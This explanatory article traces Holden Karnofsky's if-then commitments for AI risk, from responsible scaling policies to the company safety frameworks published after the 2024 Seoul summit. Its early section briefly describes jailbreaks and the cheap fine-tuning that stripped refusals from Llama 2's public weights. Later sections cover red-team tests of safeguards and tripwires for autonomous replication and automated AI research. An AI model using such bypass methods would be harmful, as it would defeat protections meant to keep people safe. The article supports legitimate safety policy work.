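# Holden Karnofsky's If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction

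## How the idea arose, 2022 to mid-2024

An if-then commitment is an AI developer's advance promise that if a model has a stated dangerous capability, the developer will delay it until stated protections are in place. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, explained the idea to readers outside the field. Companies can make such promises voluntarily, or regulators can enforce them. They appeal to Karnofsky largely because people who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on them. The protections are required whenever the capability appears, even if that is next year, and someone who thinks it never will gives up little by agreeing, beyond the cost of testing.

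Karnofsky was a visiting scholar at Carnegie when he wrote the paper. He had worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and had helped design the kind of policy the paper explains. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies whose policies he describes, and that through her he has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI. He joined Anthropic in January 2025.

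### Weights, jailbreaks and tests

These models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but this doesn't remove the underlying knowledge. A user can get at it with a jailbreak, a pattern of dialogue that leads the model to break its rules. Someone who has the weights can do so more easily, by removing the refusals with a little further training. Karnofsky cites experiments in which researchers did this cheaply to Llama 2, whose weights Meta had made public.

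Leaving the dangerous material out of training has practical problems, though it looks like a cleaner fix. The developer would have to find all the relevant chemistry and biology before an expensive training run, and fixing any omission would mean another expensive run. The resulting model might also be worse at ordinary science.

Deploying a model means letting people use it, while developing one means training it and building on it in-house. A company that doesn't deploy a model prevents the public from jailbreaking it, but a thief might still steal the weights from the company's servers. Most if-then commitments therefore cover security as well as deployment and, at the extreme, whether the company may continue training at all.

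The "if" part depends on knowing what a model can do, which developers test with capability evaluations. These range from multiple-choice biology questions to uplift trials, which compare how well people do on a stand-in for a dangerous task with the model and with only ordinary resources. Anthropic ran an uplift trial on Claude 3, released in early 2024. People using a version without safeguards answered harmful biology questions a little more accurately, and faster, than people with only internet search. With the safeguards on, Anthropic found no difference. Evaluations can underestimate a model if testers prompt it poorly, or overestimate it if it memorised similar questions in training.

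### Nearcasting and the first sketch of a standard

Karnofsky had been working towards the idea for about two years. He thought AI might soon become transformative, meaning powerful enough to speed up science and technology until the world became deeply unfamiliar. But he found it hard to say what anyone should do about that, since an action that helps in one possible future can do harm in another. To get around this, he proposed "nearcasting" in August 2022, which means asking what the right decisions would be if transformative AI arrived in a world otherwise much like today's, for instance if it were developed soon and with roughly today's methods. He adapted the word from "nowcasting", such as estimating who would win an election if it were held today.

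Karnofsky used nearcasts as a starting point for asking how the real future might differ, without claiming that events would go as they described. He also used them to focus on the futures that leave the least time to prepare. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later.

His scenario featured a fictional company, Magma, a name he borrowed from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma expects it could build transformative AI within a year, and it can hold a system back for six months to two years without a rival deploying something comparable. That last assumption is important because it gives a careful company time to work on safety.

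In September 2022 he used the scenario to study what he called the deployment problem, which is the question of when a developer should build and release powerful AI if it is unsure how safe its systems are and how close its rivals have come. Magma may cause a catastrophe if it goes ahead, but someone less careful may cause one if it holds back. So he added a second body, the IAIA, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could be anything from a private non-profit to a treaty-backed agency. It would track AI projects and act to censure or shut down the dangerous ones. He wanted it to be flexible and to draw its influence from expertise and informal legitimacy. In a footnote he explained that he was mostly not imagining a formal if-then scheme, in which the body must take some pre-specified action once a verifiable event occurs.

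In 2023 Karnofsky published what he called a playbook against misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. It covered four kinds of work: alignment research, information security, careful AI companies, and standards with monitoring. Under standards, he sketched a rough, voluntary if-then rule. If a model seems able to replicate on its own in the outside world, its developer may not deploy it, or scale up significantly at all, without strong assurances of security and alignment. Reputable outsiders would test the security, and the developer would explain publicly why it believed the model was aligned. The Carnegie paper's main example has the same if-then form, but the capability is help in making weapons.

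He expected companies to bend such a rule. A company could pick a lenient auditor, or drop the standard and only have to say so. He still thought the rule worth having, because once several leading companies had signed up, the holdouts would look odd and might have more trouble attracting staff and customers. His larger hope was that governments, which seemed to him to prefer copying what already works, would take over the tests and hire the people who had designed them. He also saw a serious risk that standards would slow careful developers and let careless ones overtake them, but he thought pressure from staff, customers and eventually regulators might contain it.

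Karnofsky does not present the Carnegie paper as a sequel to these posts, so they are evidence of his thinking but not of how he drafted the paper. Still, both the posts and the paper describe commitments that start as voluntary and are later handed over to regulators.

### The work with METR

In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Together they defined "responsible scaling policies" and argued for them publicly. Scaling is the industry's word for training ever larger models, and a responsible scaling policy sets out which protections a company needs before it scales further. Karnofsky also privately encouraged companies to adopt one.

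In February 2026, while explaining why Anthropic had rewritten its policy, he listed the three goals he had had at the outset:

- **A forcing function.** A company that has publicly called it unsafe to train a certain model without certain protections will try hard to have those protections ready. The promise need not be ironclad for this to work, since the company will want to avoid the embarrassment of falling short.
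- **A testbed for regulation.** Lawmakers can more easily require a measure that leading companies already practise or endorse. Karnofsky hoped that company practice would become a floor if political will was strong, and thought it might be the best anyone could get if political will was weak.
- **Common knowledge about risk.** Companies would have to connect the abilities they tested for with particular ways in which harm could come about, and outsiders would get a better idea of whether AI was becoming dangerous.

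Karnofsky wrote that a substantial voluntary pause in AI development was not a core goal. He thought it just about possible that a few developers far ahead of the rest could slow things down, but said this had never been a major part of the hope. He was defending the removal of an implied promise to pause, so his account is worth comparing with what he and others wrote in 2023.

The comparison mostly supports him, since neither his 2023 post nor METR's introduction to responsible scaling policies reads like a plan for one company to stop alone. In *We're Not Ready*, posted on 27 October, Karnofsky (2023) responded to people who wanted him to state publicly whether he favoured an AI pause. He wrote that the world would pause immediately if it were all up to him, but that it was not, and that he was less certain a partial pause would be good. He described responsible scaling policies as a compromise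 with people who did not share his views, and he thought that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly end up stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves. METR's post suggested that companies leave themselves an escape clause in case less careful rivals pressed ahead.

Pausing was nonetheless more prominent in 2023 than the later list of goals suggests. In his October post, Karnofsky defended attempts to build consensus around "conditional pauses". Another advocate, who had been helping to refine the idea, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that early policies, such as Anthropic's, reduced risk partly by making a pause more likely if protections could not be ready quickly enough. A reader at the time could reasonably have thought that the prospect of a pause was a large part of the idea's purpose.

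### The first three company policies

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A model would count as ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe, with biological weapons as the first concern, or if it passed half of a set of tasks meant to reveal early signs of autonomous replication. Anthropic would then have to store the weights so securely that criminals or terrorists would be unlikely to steal them, and even a state could not do so without significant expense. It could release the model only after expert testers had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

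The policy included a buffer so that protections would be required before a model developed the dangerous ability. Anthropic would run its tests at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. It aimed to set the tests so that a model would trigger them at about one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the level of concern. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test could therefore grow fourfold in effective compute before the next and still be below that level.

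If the protections weren't ready in time, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment. Commenters under Karnofsky's October post argued about how much this commitment mattered. One saw the ASL-3 security measures as a checklist that Anthropic could complete whenever it chose, so the company would never be unable to continue. Another replied that the measures had to come before the model, and that this alone could force a wait. He granted that a lot depended on ASL-4, which Anthropic had promised to define by the time it reached ASL-3. The sceptic has a point about security, because a requirement that a company can meet by spending money differs from one that might need a scientific breakthrough. Karnofsky quotes a passage in which Anthropic acknowledged that the higher levels might need such breakthroughs.

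OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which it marked "Beta". It rated models before and after protections as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk, one of which was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would deploy a model only if its rating after protections was medium or below, and develop it further only if that rating was high or below.

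Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, was the loosest of the three. The company defined Critical Capability Levels and listed security and deployment protections of increasing strictness. One of the levels was for a model that significantly helps a non-expert to develop known biological threats. But the company did not specify which protections each capability required. As Karnofsky notes, it would decide case by case, and it planned to match protections to capabilities in a later version. If a model reached the warning level too early, Google DeepMind would either put deployment or development on hold or "implement additional protocols".

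All three companies described their policies as preliminary. Governments and scientists outside the companies were also interested by then. The UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 had "responsible capability scaling" on its programme, and participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety explored similar ideas in March 2024.

### Where the phrase came from

Each company had its own vocabulary, and Karnofsky needed a neutral term. In his acknowledgements he credits "if-then commitments" to "this paper", without giving a title. The source that fits is a consensus paper by two dozen researchers, which exists in two versions. The earlier one, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), urged major AI companies to lay out if-then commitments promptly, and defined them as specific safety measures to take if specific "red-line capabilities" appear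 in their systems. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2023), a research group at Berkeley, dates that version to 24 October 2023. *Science* published the later one, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, on 20 May 2024, with almost the same sentence. Karnofsky may have meant either version, but the phrase predates the *Science* article by at least almost seven months.

In the *Science* version, Bengio and colleagues also argued for conditional policies because nobody knows how fast AI will advance. They wanted policies that take effect automatically at certain milestones, becoming strict if progress is rapid and relaxing if it slows. They added that evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, so any decision that depends on a model staying below a red line needs a large safety margin.

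Like Karnofsky, they saw company promises as a bridge to regulation. But their definition mentions only safety measures, and they assigned governments the power to halt development. Meanwhile, the companies had written provisions for pausing into their policies. Karnofsky combined the two ideas in his version of an if-then commitment, in which the developer promises both to take safety measures and to pause.

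## What the September 2024 paper proposes

Karnofsky explains if-then commitments through one extended example. He wrote it himself instead of taking it from a company's policy, so that commercial and legal concerns would not complicate it. The example concerns the danger of a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them would want to misuse it, but a capable enough model could supply it to anyone.

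### The example commitment

Karnofsky calls the capability in the "if" part a tripwire. In his example, a model crosses the tripwire if it can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His notes say that this person probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise, and that a substantial chance means, for instance, more than 10 percent. He does not define "catastrophically damaging" exactly, but mentions Covid-19, with its estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point.

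If a model has this capability, its developer must meet two conditions:

- **Deployment.** The developer may deploy the model only in ways that make even a determined user reliably fail to get such advice.
- **Storage.** The developer may keep the weights only where a terrorist or terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them.

A developer that can't do this should not deploy the model or even store it. The storage condition also applies during training, since a company cannot train a model without storing it. Karnofsky therefore expects that a developer without adequate security would have to pause once it saw warning signs.

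Karnofsky suggests checking the deployment condition with a "red team", perhaps from outside the company, that approves the protections only if it has tried and failed to get around them. Security is harder to specify because one weak practice can undo many strong ones. He refers readers to guidelines from RAND, an American research organisation, on protecting model weights against different kinds of attacker.

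Karnofsky provisionally assumes that some version of this commitment has benefits that outweigh its drawbacks. He doesn't try to show this, because it depends on which weapons the commitment covers and how likely they are to be used.

### Testing for the tripwire

In the ideal experiment, researchers would ask determined people without expertise to make and release a weapon, giving some of them the model and the rest only ordinary resources such as search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes a range of substitutes.

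The closest substitute is an uplift trial in a laboratory, with harmless tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the work. Such trials are slow and expensive. Researchers can also replace the model with a human expert who advises novices over a chat service. This shows which steps are hardest and where advice helps most, though not how any particular model would perform. If novices fail even with an expert's advice, a model with the same knowledge is less worrying. Researchers can afterwards turn the conversations into quicker automated tests.

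Sets of questions on chemistry and biology are at the easy end, and were the most common kind of test when Karnofsky wrote. A model that can't answer them probably can't guide a novice through months of practical work, but one that answers them well may not be able to either.

Question sets were therefore useful while models did badly on them. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (December 2024), Karnofsky warned that as models improved, easy tests would provide neither reassurance nor clear signs of danger. He proposed pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. If a model did well on that test, developers would have no practical way left to show it was safe, and he thought they should then assume a strong possibility that it had the dangerous capability.

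Hard tests also need a fair number of participants. Karnofsky gives no sample size, but a simple calculation, which is not in his papers, gives a rough idea. Suppose each participant who uses the model has a 10 percent chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that they all fail is about 4.7 percent with 29 participants (0.9^29) and just over 5 percent with 28. By the usual 5 percent convention, a developer therefore needs about 29 participants, all of whom fail, to reject a success rate of 10 percent or more. If the true rate were 5 percent, all 29 would still fail about 23 percent of the time. If each participant had the full $50,000 and six months, this group would cost about $1.45 million, not counting a control group.

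### How much room the buffer leaves

Karnofsky also suggests a buffer. His most detailed example is the one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which has a fourfold testing interval and a sixfold margin.

Suppose a model first triggers the test at 1 unit of effective compute and becomes dangerous at 6. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model just before it reaches 1 unit, and the model does not trigger the test. It does trigger the next test, just before 4 units, and training stops at about two-thirds of the dangerous level. If Anthropic had skipped that test, the model could have reached almost 16 units before the following one.

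The remaining margin also has to cover other errors. Better prompting or further training can make a finished model more capable, so Anthropic also promised to test every three months. It counted a model as dangerous if extra training costing less than 1 percent as much as the original training could bring out the ability. But the sixfold margin was only a target, because Anthropic couldn't know that a test triggers at one-sixth of the dangerous level without knowing where that level is. It acknowledged that tests for weapons risks were "fundamentally difficult".

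If a model triggered a test before the protections were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It would keep training paused if the model was close to the dangerous level. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic could also decide that the test had been too cautious, write a new one, update its policy and continue. A provision like this is necessary when tests are this rough, but it leaves the decision to the company that the pause would harm.

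### Can people who disagree about timing agree on a promise?

In October 2023, Karnofsky described three groups who did not share his wish for a global pause. The first thought the risks of AI were remote or ridiculous. The second took them seriously but expected safety work to keep up, helped by access to more advanced models. The third thought the risks were real but fairly small, and cared more about keeping the United States ahead. He thought all three should be able to support a promise to pause under certain conditions.

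METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) similarly argued that development would stop if dangerous capabilities appeared and continue if they did not, provided the tests were accurate enough. Transformer, a publication covering AI, later called the approach "worldview-agnostic".

The argument removes the need to agree on a date, but people would still have to agree on the tripwire. Someone could accept the form of Karnofsky's example and still think that 10 percent should be 1 percent, or that the novice should be a biology graduate. He offers his figures only as illustrations. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reported that there was still no authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds.

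People who disagree about the risks can also disagree about how to interpret the evidence. Karnofsky concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has a tripwire capability, and that people who think the risks are huge and imminent may never find the framework cautious enough. A sceptic can attribute a worrying result to the model having memorised similar questions.

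A sceptic gives up little by making the promise only if the tests give no false alarms. METR was not sure that anyone could build tests that caught early warning signs without constant false alarms. A buffer adds to this problem because it deliberately triggers the protections early. A sceptic who signed up could end up delaying a product over a danger they never expected to appear.

The promise may also offer too little to people more worried than Karnofsky. Siméon Campos, who had worked on AI standards in European and international bodies, argued in a comment posted as simeon c that the policies were a good compromise only with people more optimistic than Karnofsky.

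Karnofsky's narrower claim is less vulnerable to these difficulties. In his October 2023 post, he argued that people who agree that some conditions would justify a pause need not agree that those are the only ones, and that they can revise the conditions later. Such agreement would be progress, since testers can at least gather evidence about what a model can do now, which is easier than settling when a future one will arrive. But people who agree that a pause might be needed may still be far from agreeing on when to pause.

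### Six candidate tripwires

In his December 2024 paper, Karnofsky considered which capabilities should count as thresholds. Until then, he noted, companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. He looked for capabilities that might emerge fairly soon, could plausibly lead to serious harm, and would require difficult protections, since developers can apply easy ones early. He also wanted each description to be precise enough to guide a limit eval.

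Karnofsky looked for risks with either a "nontrivial" likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a "substantial" likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion, after allowing for how society would respond. He gives fraud as an example of a harm that might not qualify, because banks could improve their defences after the first incidents.

| Candidate tripwire | Possible limit eval |
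|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | Amateurs use the model to attempt a safe task of similar difficulty |
| Raising a moderately resourced state's weapons programme to the level of a top expert team | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally require top experts |
| Raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of leading intelligence services | Cyber specialists attempt difficult attacks on partners who have agreed to take part |
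| Dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws | Researchers who look for such flaws see whether the model makes them much faster |
| Dramatically lowering the cost of professional persuasion | Persuasion experts use the model to try to beat the best existing methods in a randomised trial |
| Automating AI research, or dramatically speeding it up | The model attempts work done by AI researchers, while developers watch for faster overall progress |

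Karnofsky thought the case for the two cyber tripwires was probably weaker than for some of the other tripwires among the six. He thought the best response to persuasion capabilities might sometimes be to allow their wide use, because a ban would favour people willing to break the rules. In his 2023 sketch, the trigger was a model's ability to replicate on its own. The 2024 list does not include that capability, and AI research is its only tripwire from the category he calls autonomy.

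### Open models

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards. Karnofsky sees a case for promising not to publish the weights of a model that has the tripwire capability. But he thinks open models have large benefits, including for safety researchers who would otherwise depend on companies for access. Some risks might be serious enough to justify tighter security at a company that keeps its weights private, but not to justify giving up those benefits. He therefore leaves open whether any particular commitment makes sense for open models.

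This is hard to reconcile with his own example. A developer can't publish a model's weights and also keep them where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them, so the storage condition already rules out open release. Exempting open models would require changing the condition or setting a higher tripwire for them. Karnofsky did have some reason to expect open developers to negotiate, since representatives of Meta had said that the company would not necessarily release weights in every case and was working on "no-go lines".

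### From voluntary promises to regulation

Karnofsky suggested that over the next one to two years, more companies, governments and civil society groups might publish commitments, while early adopters learned which tests and protections were practical. After that, the emphasis could move to formal industry standards and outside audits. Regulation could follow once practices were mature enough, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now" (around September 2026). In the meantime, he wanted policymakers to encourage companies to develop commitments without prescribing their content.

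Three months later, Karnofsky (2024) was less optimistic about the underlying science, writing in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that solid and widely used risk management for AI could take decades to develop. The two timescales can both hold only if governments regulate before the science is settled. He acknowledged that this is difficult because a company can revise its policy whenever it likes, while each change to a law can mean a new political battle.

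He suggested requiring companies to publish their risk practices and submit to outside audits, while leaving the details to them. He also suggested government institutes with limited powers, and laws to guide courts in cases of actual or imminent harm. Transformer favoured a similar middle course, in which governments make companies write and keep commitments but don't dictate the contents. It cited reports of rushed safety testing at OpenAI as a sign that companies would ignore unenforced promises.

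### Limitations and the escape clause

Because the science is young, Karnofsky presents the commitments as experiments and warns that many of the tests then in use could look ill-conceived after another year or two. He also concedes that nobody should assume the commitments will be ready if dangerous capabilities arrive in the next few years, which weakens the proposal in the case that worries him most.

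The most important risks may also be ones that nobody has thought of. Karnofsky replies that some protections, such as strong security for model weights, would help against many different threats. That is plausible for threats that depend on stealing the weights, but such security helps less with harms that build up through many small incidents. For those, he thinks it may be better to watch for problems and react.

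Karnofsky doesn't expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long. He also expects dangerous capabilities to become cheaper to build, which will bring in developers who never promised anything. He therefore thinks regulation will be needed, and probably international coordination. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* had also argued that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation.

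That leaves the danger that careful companies slow down while careless ones overtake them. Karnofsky notes that almost any way of reducing AI risk has this problem, and that weak security also helps careless rivals, who can steal the weights. For early voluntary commitments he suggests an escape clause, but the versions in circulation differed a good deal:

- Karnofsky's own sample wording lets a company stop following its commitments if a rival that isn't following them is close to building more capable models.
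- METR's version applies only if the company thinks the risks from its rivals are unacceptably high and has exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company must then tell its employees, its board and the government that its own development is no longer safe.
- Anthropic's 2023 policy reserved any substantial loosening for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and then only in consultation with governments.

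Karnofsky's wording is the easiest to invoke, but he directs readers to METR's stricter language, which he quotes in a note. In his February 2026 post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he said that METR's language reflected an overestimate of how well tests would inform the world about the risks.

### Campos's critique

Campos had published a longer critique in October 2023. He compared responsible scaling policies with ordinary risk management, in which an organisation first decides how much risk is acceptable, stating the likelihood and severity of the harm. American nuclear regulators, for example, require reactor designs to keep the estimated frequency of core damage at or below once in 10,000 years. The AI policies listed worrying capabilities instead. When Anthropic called an outcome "unlikely", Campos wrote, it made a huge difference whether that meant one in ten or one in a thousand.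 If the outcome did occur, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or had been unlucky.

Karnofsky's example partly answers this objection. His figures for the novice's money, time and chance of success are more specific than anything in the company policies he quotes. But the 10 percent is the chance that one person succeeds once they try. Estimating the risk of a catastrophe would also require knowing how many people would try and how often the safeguards would fail. Karnofsky estimates neither, and he doesn't say what level of risk would be acceptable. His two conditions also depend on "reliably fail" and "highly unlikely", which are open to the same objection as Anthropic's "unlikely". The December paper gives dollar figures for the damage but still describes the likelihood in words.

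Karnofsky replied more fully to critics of vague commitments in his December 2024 article on risk management. He argued that nuclear regulators assess a limited set of known failures, whereas the AI systems in question don't exist yet and have no accident record. Demanding rigour now, in his view, would probably lead to no commitments at all. He thought critics would do better to ask how often companies revised their policies and whether they resolved the questions they had left open.

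This is a good reason to start with imprecise commitments, but it doesn't solve Campos's problem of how outsiders could hold a company to them. Rough numbers were also possible. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tentatively suggested ranges for the yearly risk at which each of Anthropic's safety levels should begin, with one in 10,000 as an example for ASL-4. Such figures would have been guesses, but outsiders could have challenged them. Companies still mostly use capabilities as a stand-in for risk, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

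Campos also attacked METR's escape clause, which he called the "white knight clause". It lets a company go ahead with dangerous work if it believes others are worse. He argued that every leading developer could believe this about its rivals, so the clause effectively voids the commitment. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weaker form, but didn't think a company should decide whether to increase catastrophic risk for everyone else.

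Karnofsky doesn't say who should decide. His sample clause leaves the decision with the company and requires less justification than the one Campos had criticised. A promise with no escape clause would not necessarily be firmer, since a company can always rewrite a voluntary policy. METR's version adds a public deterrent, because a company that used it would have to admit that its own work had become unsafe. Karnofsky's sample wording doesn't require that admission.

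## Adoption by companies and governments since the 2024 Seoul summit

Sixteen companies promised something close to an if-then commitment at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, four months before Karnofsky's paper appeared. The British and South Korean governments hosted the summit. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as companies from China and the United Arab Emirates.

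### What the companies promised

Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The full text of the commitments is in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it planned to keep risks below them and what it would do if a model reached one. If no mitigation could keep a risk below its threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

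Karnofsky's tripwires are model capabilities, whereas the Seoul thresholds are levels of risk, which a company can judge after taking its own safeguards into account. Companies could define their thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or deployment setting, as long as it was possible to tell whether a model had breached them. Two companies could therefore sign the same text but make very different promises. The text also allows a company to change its approach if it publicly explains why. It makes no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful, although several companies later added one to their own frameworks.

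Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the phrase "if-then commitments", welcomed the companies' promises but said that regulation would have to back them up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Governments of 27 countries also promised to develop shared thresholds, including for models that help people make biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In 2026 there was still no set of thresholds that everyone accepted.

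### Who published a framework

Four more companies joined after the summit. They appear to have been 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and NVIDIA, judging by a comparison of the original signatories with METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

About half of the signatories met the February 2025 deadline. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published frameworks around the time of the Paris summit, though xAI's was a draft. NVIDIA published after the deadline. METR counted twelve frameworks in both March and December 2025. Mistral AI, 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The latest count, from a 2026 revision of a study discussed below, is also twelve. The Seoul text contains no penalty for missing the deadline, and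 some important developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed it.

The twelve documents also differ widely. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. Only six companies' documents include all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By that measure, fewer than a third of the 20 signatories have published all the parts of an if-then commitment.

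### How the frameworks differ

The table compares four frameworks as they stood in December 2025, using their biological or chemical weapons thresholds as the example.

| Company | What triggers action | What must follow | Promise to pause development | Who decides or oversees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | The model helps someone with only introductory biology to develop a biological weapon | Deployment and security protections at a level that matches the capability | Yes, if G42 can't reach the required security level | A board of four senior staff |
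| OpenAI | The model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat ("High") | Safeguards before deployment, and security during development | Only at a higher level ("Critical"), until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from an internal safety group; the board can reverse a decision |
| Meta | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe | Mitigations that reduce the risk to "moderate" | Yes, if mitigation fails | Company leadership |
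| Google DeepMind | The model gives people with low to medium resources help that adds to expected harm "at severe scale" | Safeguards chosen case by case, with a written argument that they are adequate | No firm promise, only examples of when continuing would be acceptable | An "appropriate governance function" |

The commitment closest to Karnofsky's example is from G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates. If G42 cannot reach the necessary security level, "further capabilities development of the model must be paused". G42 also describes its protections against jailbreaking and theft in terms similar to his two conditions. But a strict rule is easier to adopt when a company's models are far from triggering it, and G42 was not among the leading developers.

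Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. This is more than Karnofsky's sample escape clause requires, but less than METR's does.

Meta has a similar but less obvious exception. Its threshold applies only if the model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model would not reach it if a rival's model could already do the same. If a model appears to reach the threshold, Meta pauses to investigate whether other obstacles would still prevent the catastrophe. If they would, Meta updates its framework and assesses the model again. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, also lets the company justify a deployment on the grounds that it adds little to the risk rivals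 have already created.

These provisions address the worry about careless rivals. But when several leading companies each base their standards on the others', one company's lapse can lower the standard for all.

Some of the other frameworks have unusual rules. Magic, a small developer, promised to halt development if its models passed certain benchmark scores before it had adequate tests for dangerous capabilities. This rule covers cases where nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, which most of the other frameworks don't address. Amazon promised not to deploy a model without adequate safeguards but made no promise about developing one.

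### Grading the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined how much the twelve documents commit the companies to doing. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. They included Siméon Campos, whose earlier critique compared company policies with nuclear regulation.

Researchers drew up 65 criteria for scoring companies' frameworks, based on the practices of high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. For each criterion, a framework could score from 0 percent, if it did not mention the topic, to 100 percent. A company that wrote "we may consider" scored lower than one that wrote "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed the results.

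Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

These totals are hard to interpret. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in a field this young. They graded only what companies wrote in their frameworks, so a company with strict practices and a short document would score poorly. They also checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was any good, so a threshold set far too high could still earn full marks. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

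Some of the study's individual scores are debatable. xAI was among the four highest scorers on promises to halt development, with 50 percent, although it says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. G42 scored 25 percent or less, despite its rule that development "must" pause. No company scored more than 10 percent for setting numerical standards for its deployment safeguards, yet xAI requires its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions before it deploys them.

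The evidence that the commitments are vague is stronger, because readers can check it against the documents. No company says what probability of severe harm it would consider unacceptable. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability. Most thresholds depend on undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift". Campos raised this problem in 2023, and companies had not solved it after two years of practice.

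In two cases the wording became looser. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of the Google DeepMind and xAI frameworks:

- **Google DeepMind** had set one threshold at the point where a model doubled the 2020–2024 pace of AI research. The next version said only "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".
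- **xAI** had committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards, and later said only that it might share information with them. Its February 2025 draft also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities, and the final framework in August left those thresholds out.

The researchers note that a looser document doesn't prove that a company has become less careful in practice, since some of the original thresholds may have been bad. But neither company gave a clear justification, although the Seoul text called for reasons, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned from experience or become less careful.

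### A policy that commits a company to nothing

One critic had anticipated much of this in the week of the Paris summit by describing the laziest policy a company could write. It would set vague or extremely high thresholds and would not specify its tests. If a model crossed a threshold, the company would promise to make it safe without saying how anyone would know it had succeeded, and nobody outside the company would check. The critic thought such a policy would be little better than a promise to deploy AI safely, and that the new frameworks from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were basically like this.

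The critic conceded that this was too harsh on xAI after a reader pointed out that the company's draft had concrete thresholds. The critic still questioned what the numbers would measure, since a model can refuse nearly every question in a standard set and still be jailbroken by a skilled user. The critic preferred a red-team test like the one in Karnofsky's example, but would also let safeguards pass if breaking them was so difficult that the model was no real help.

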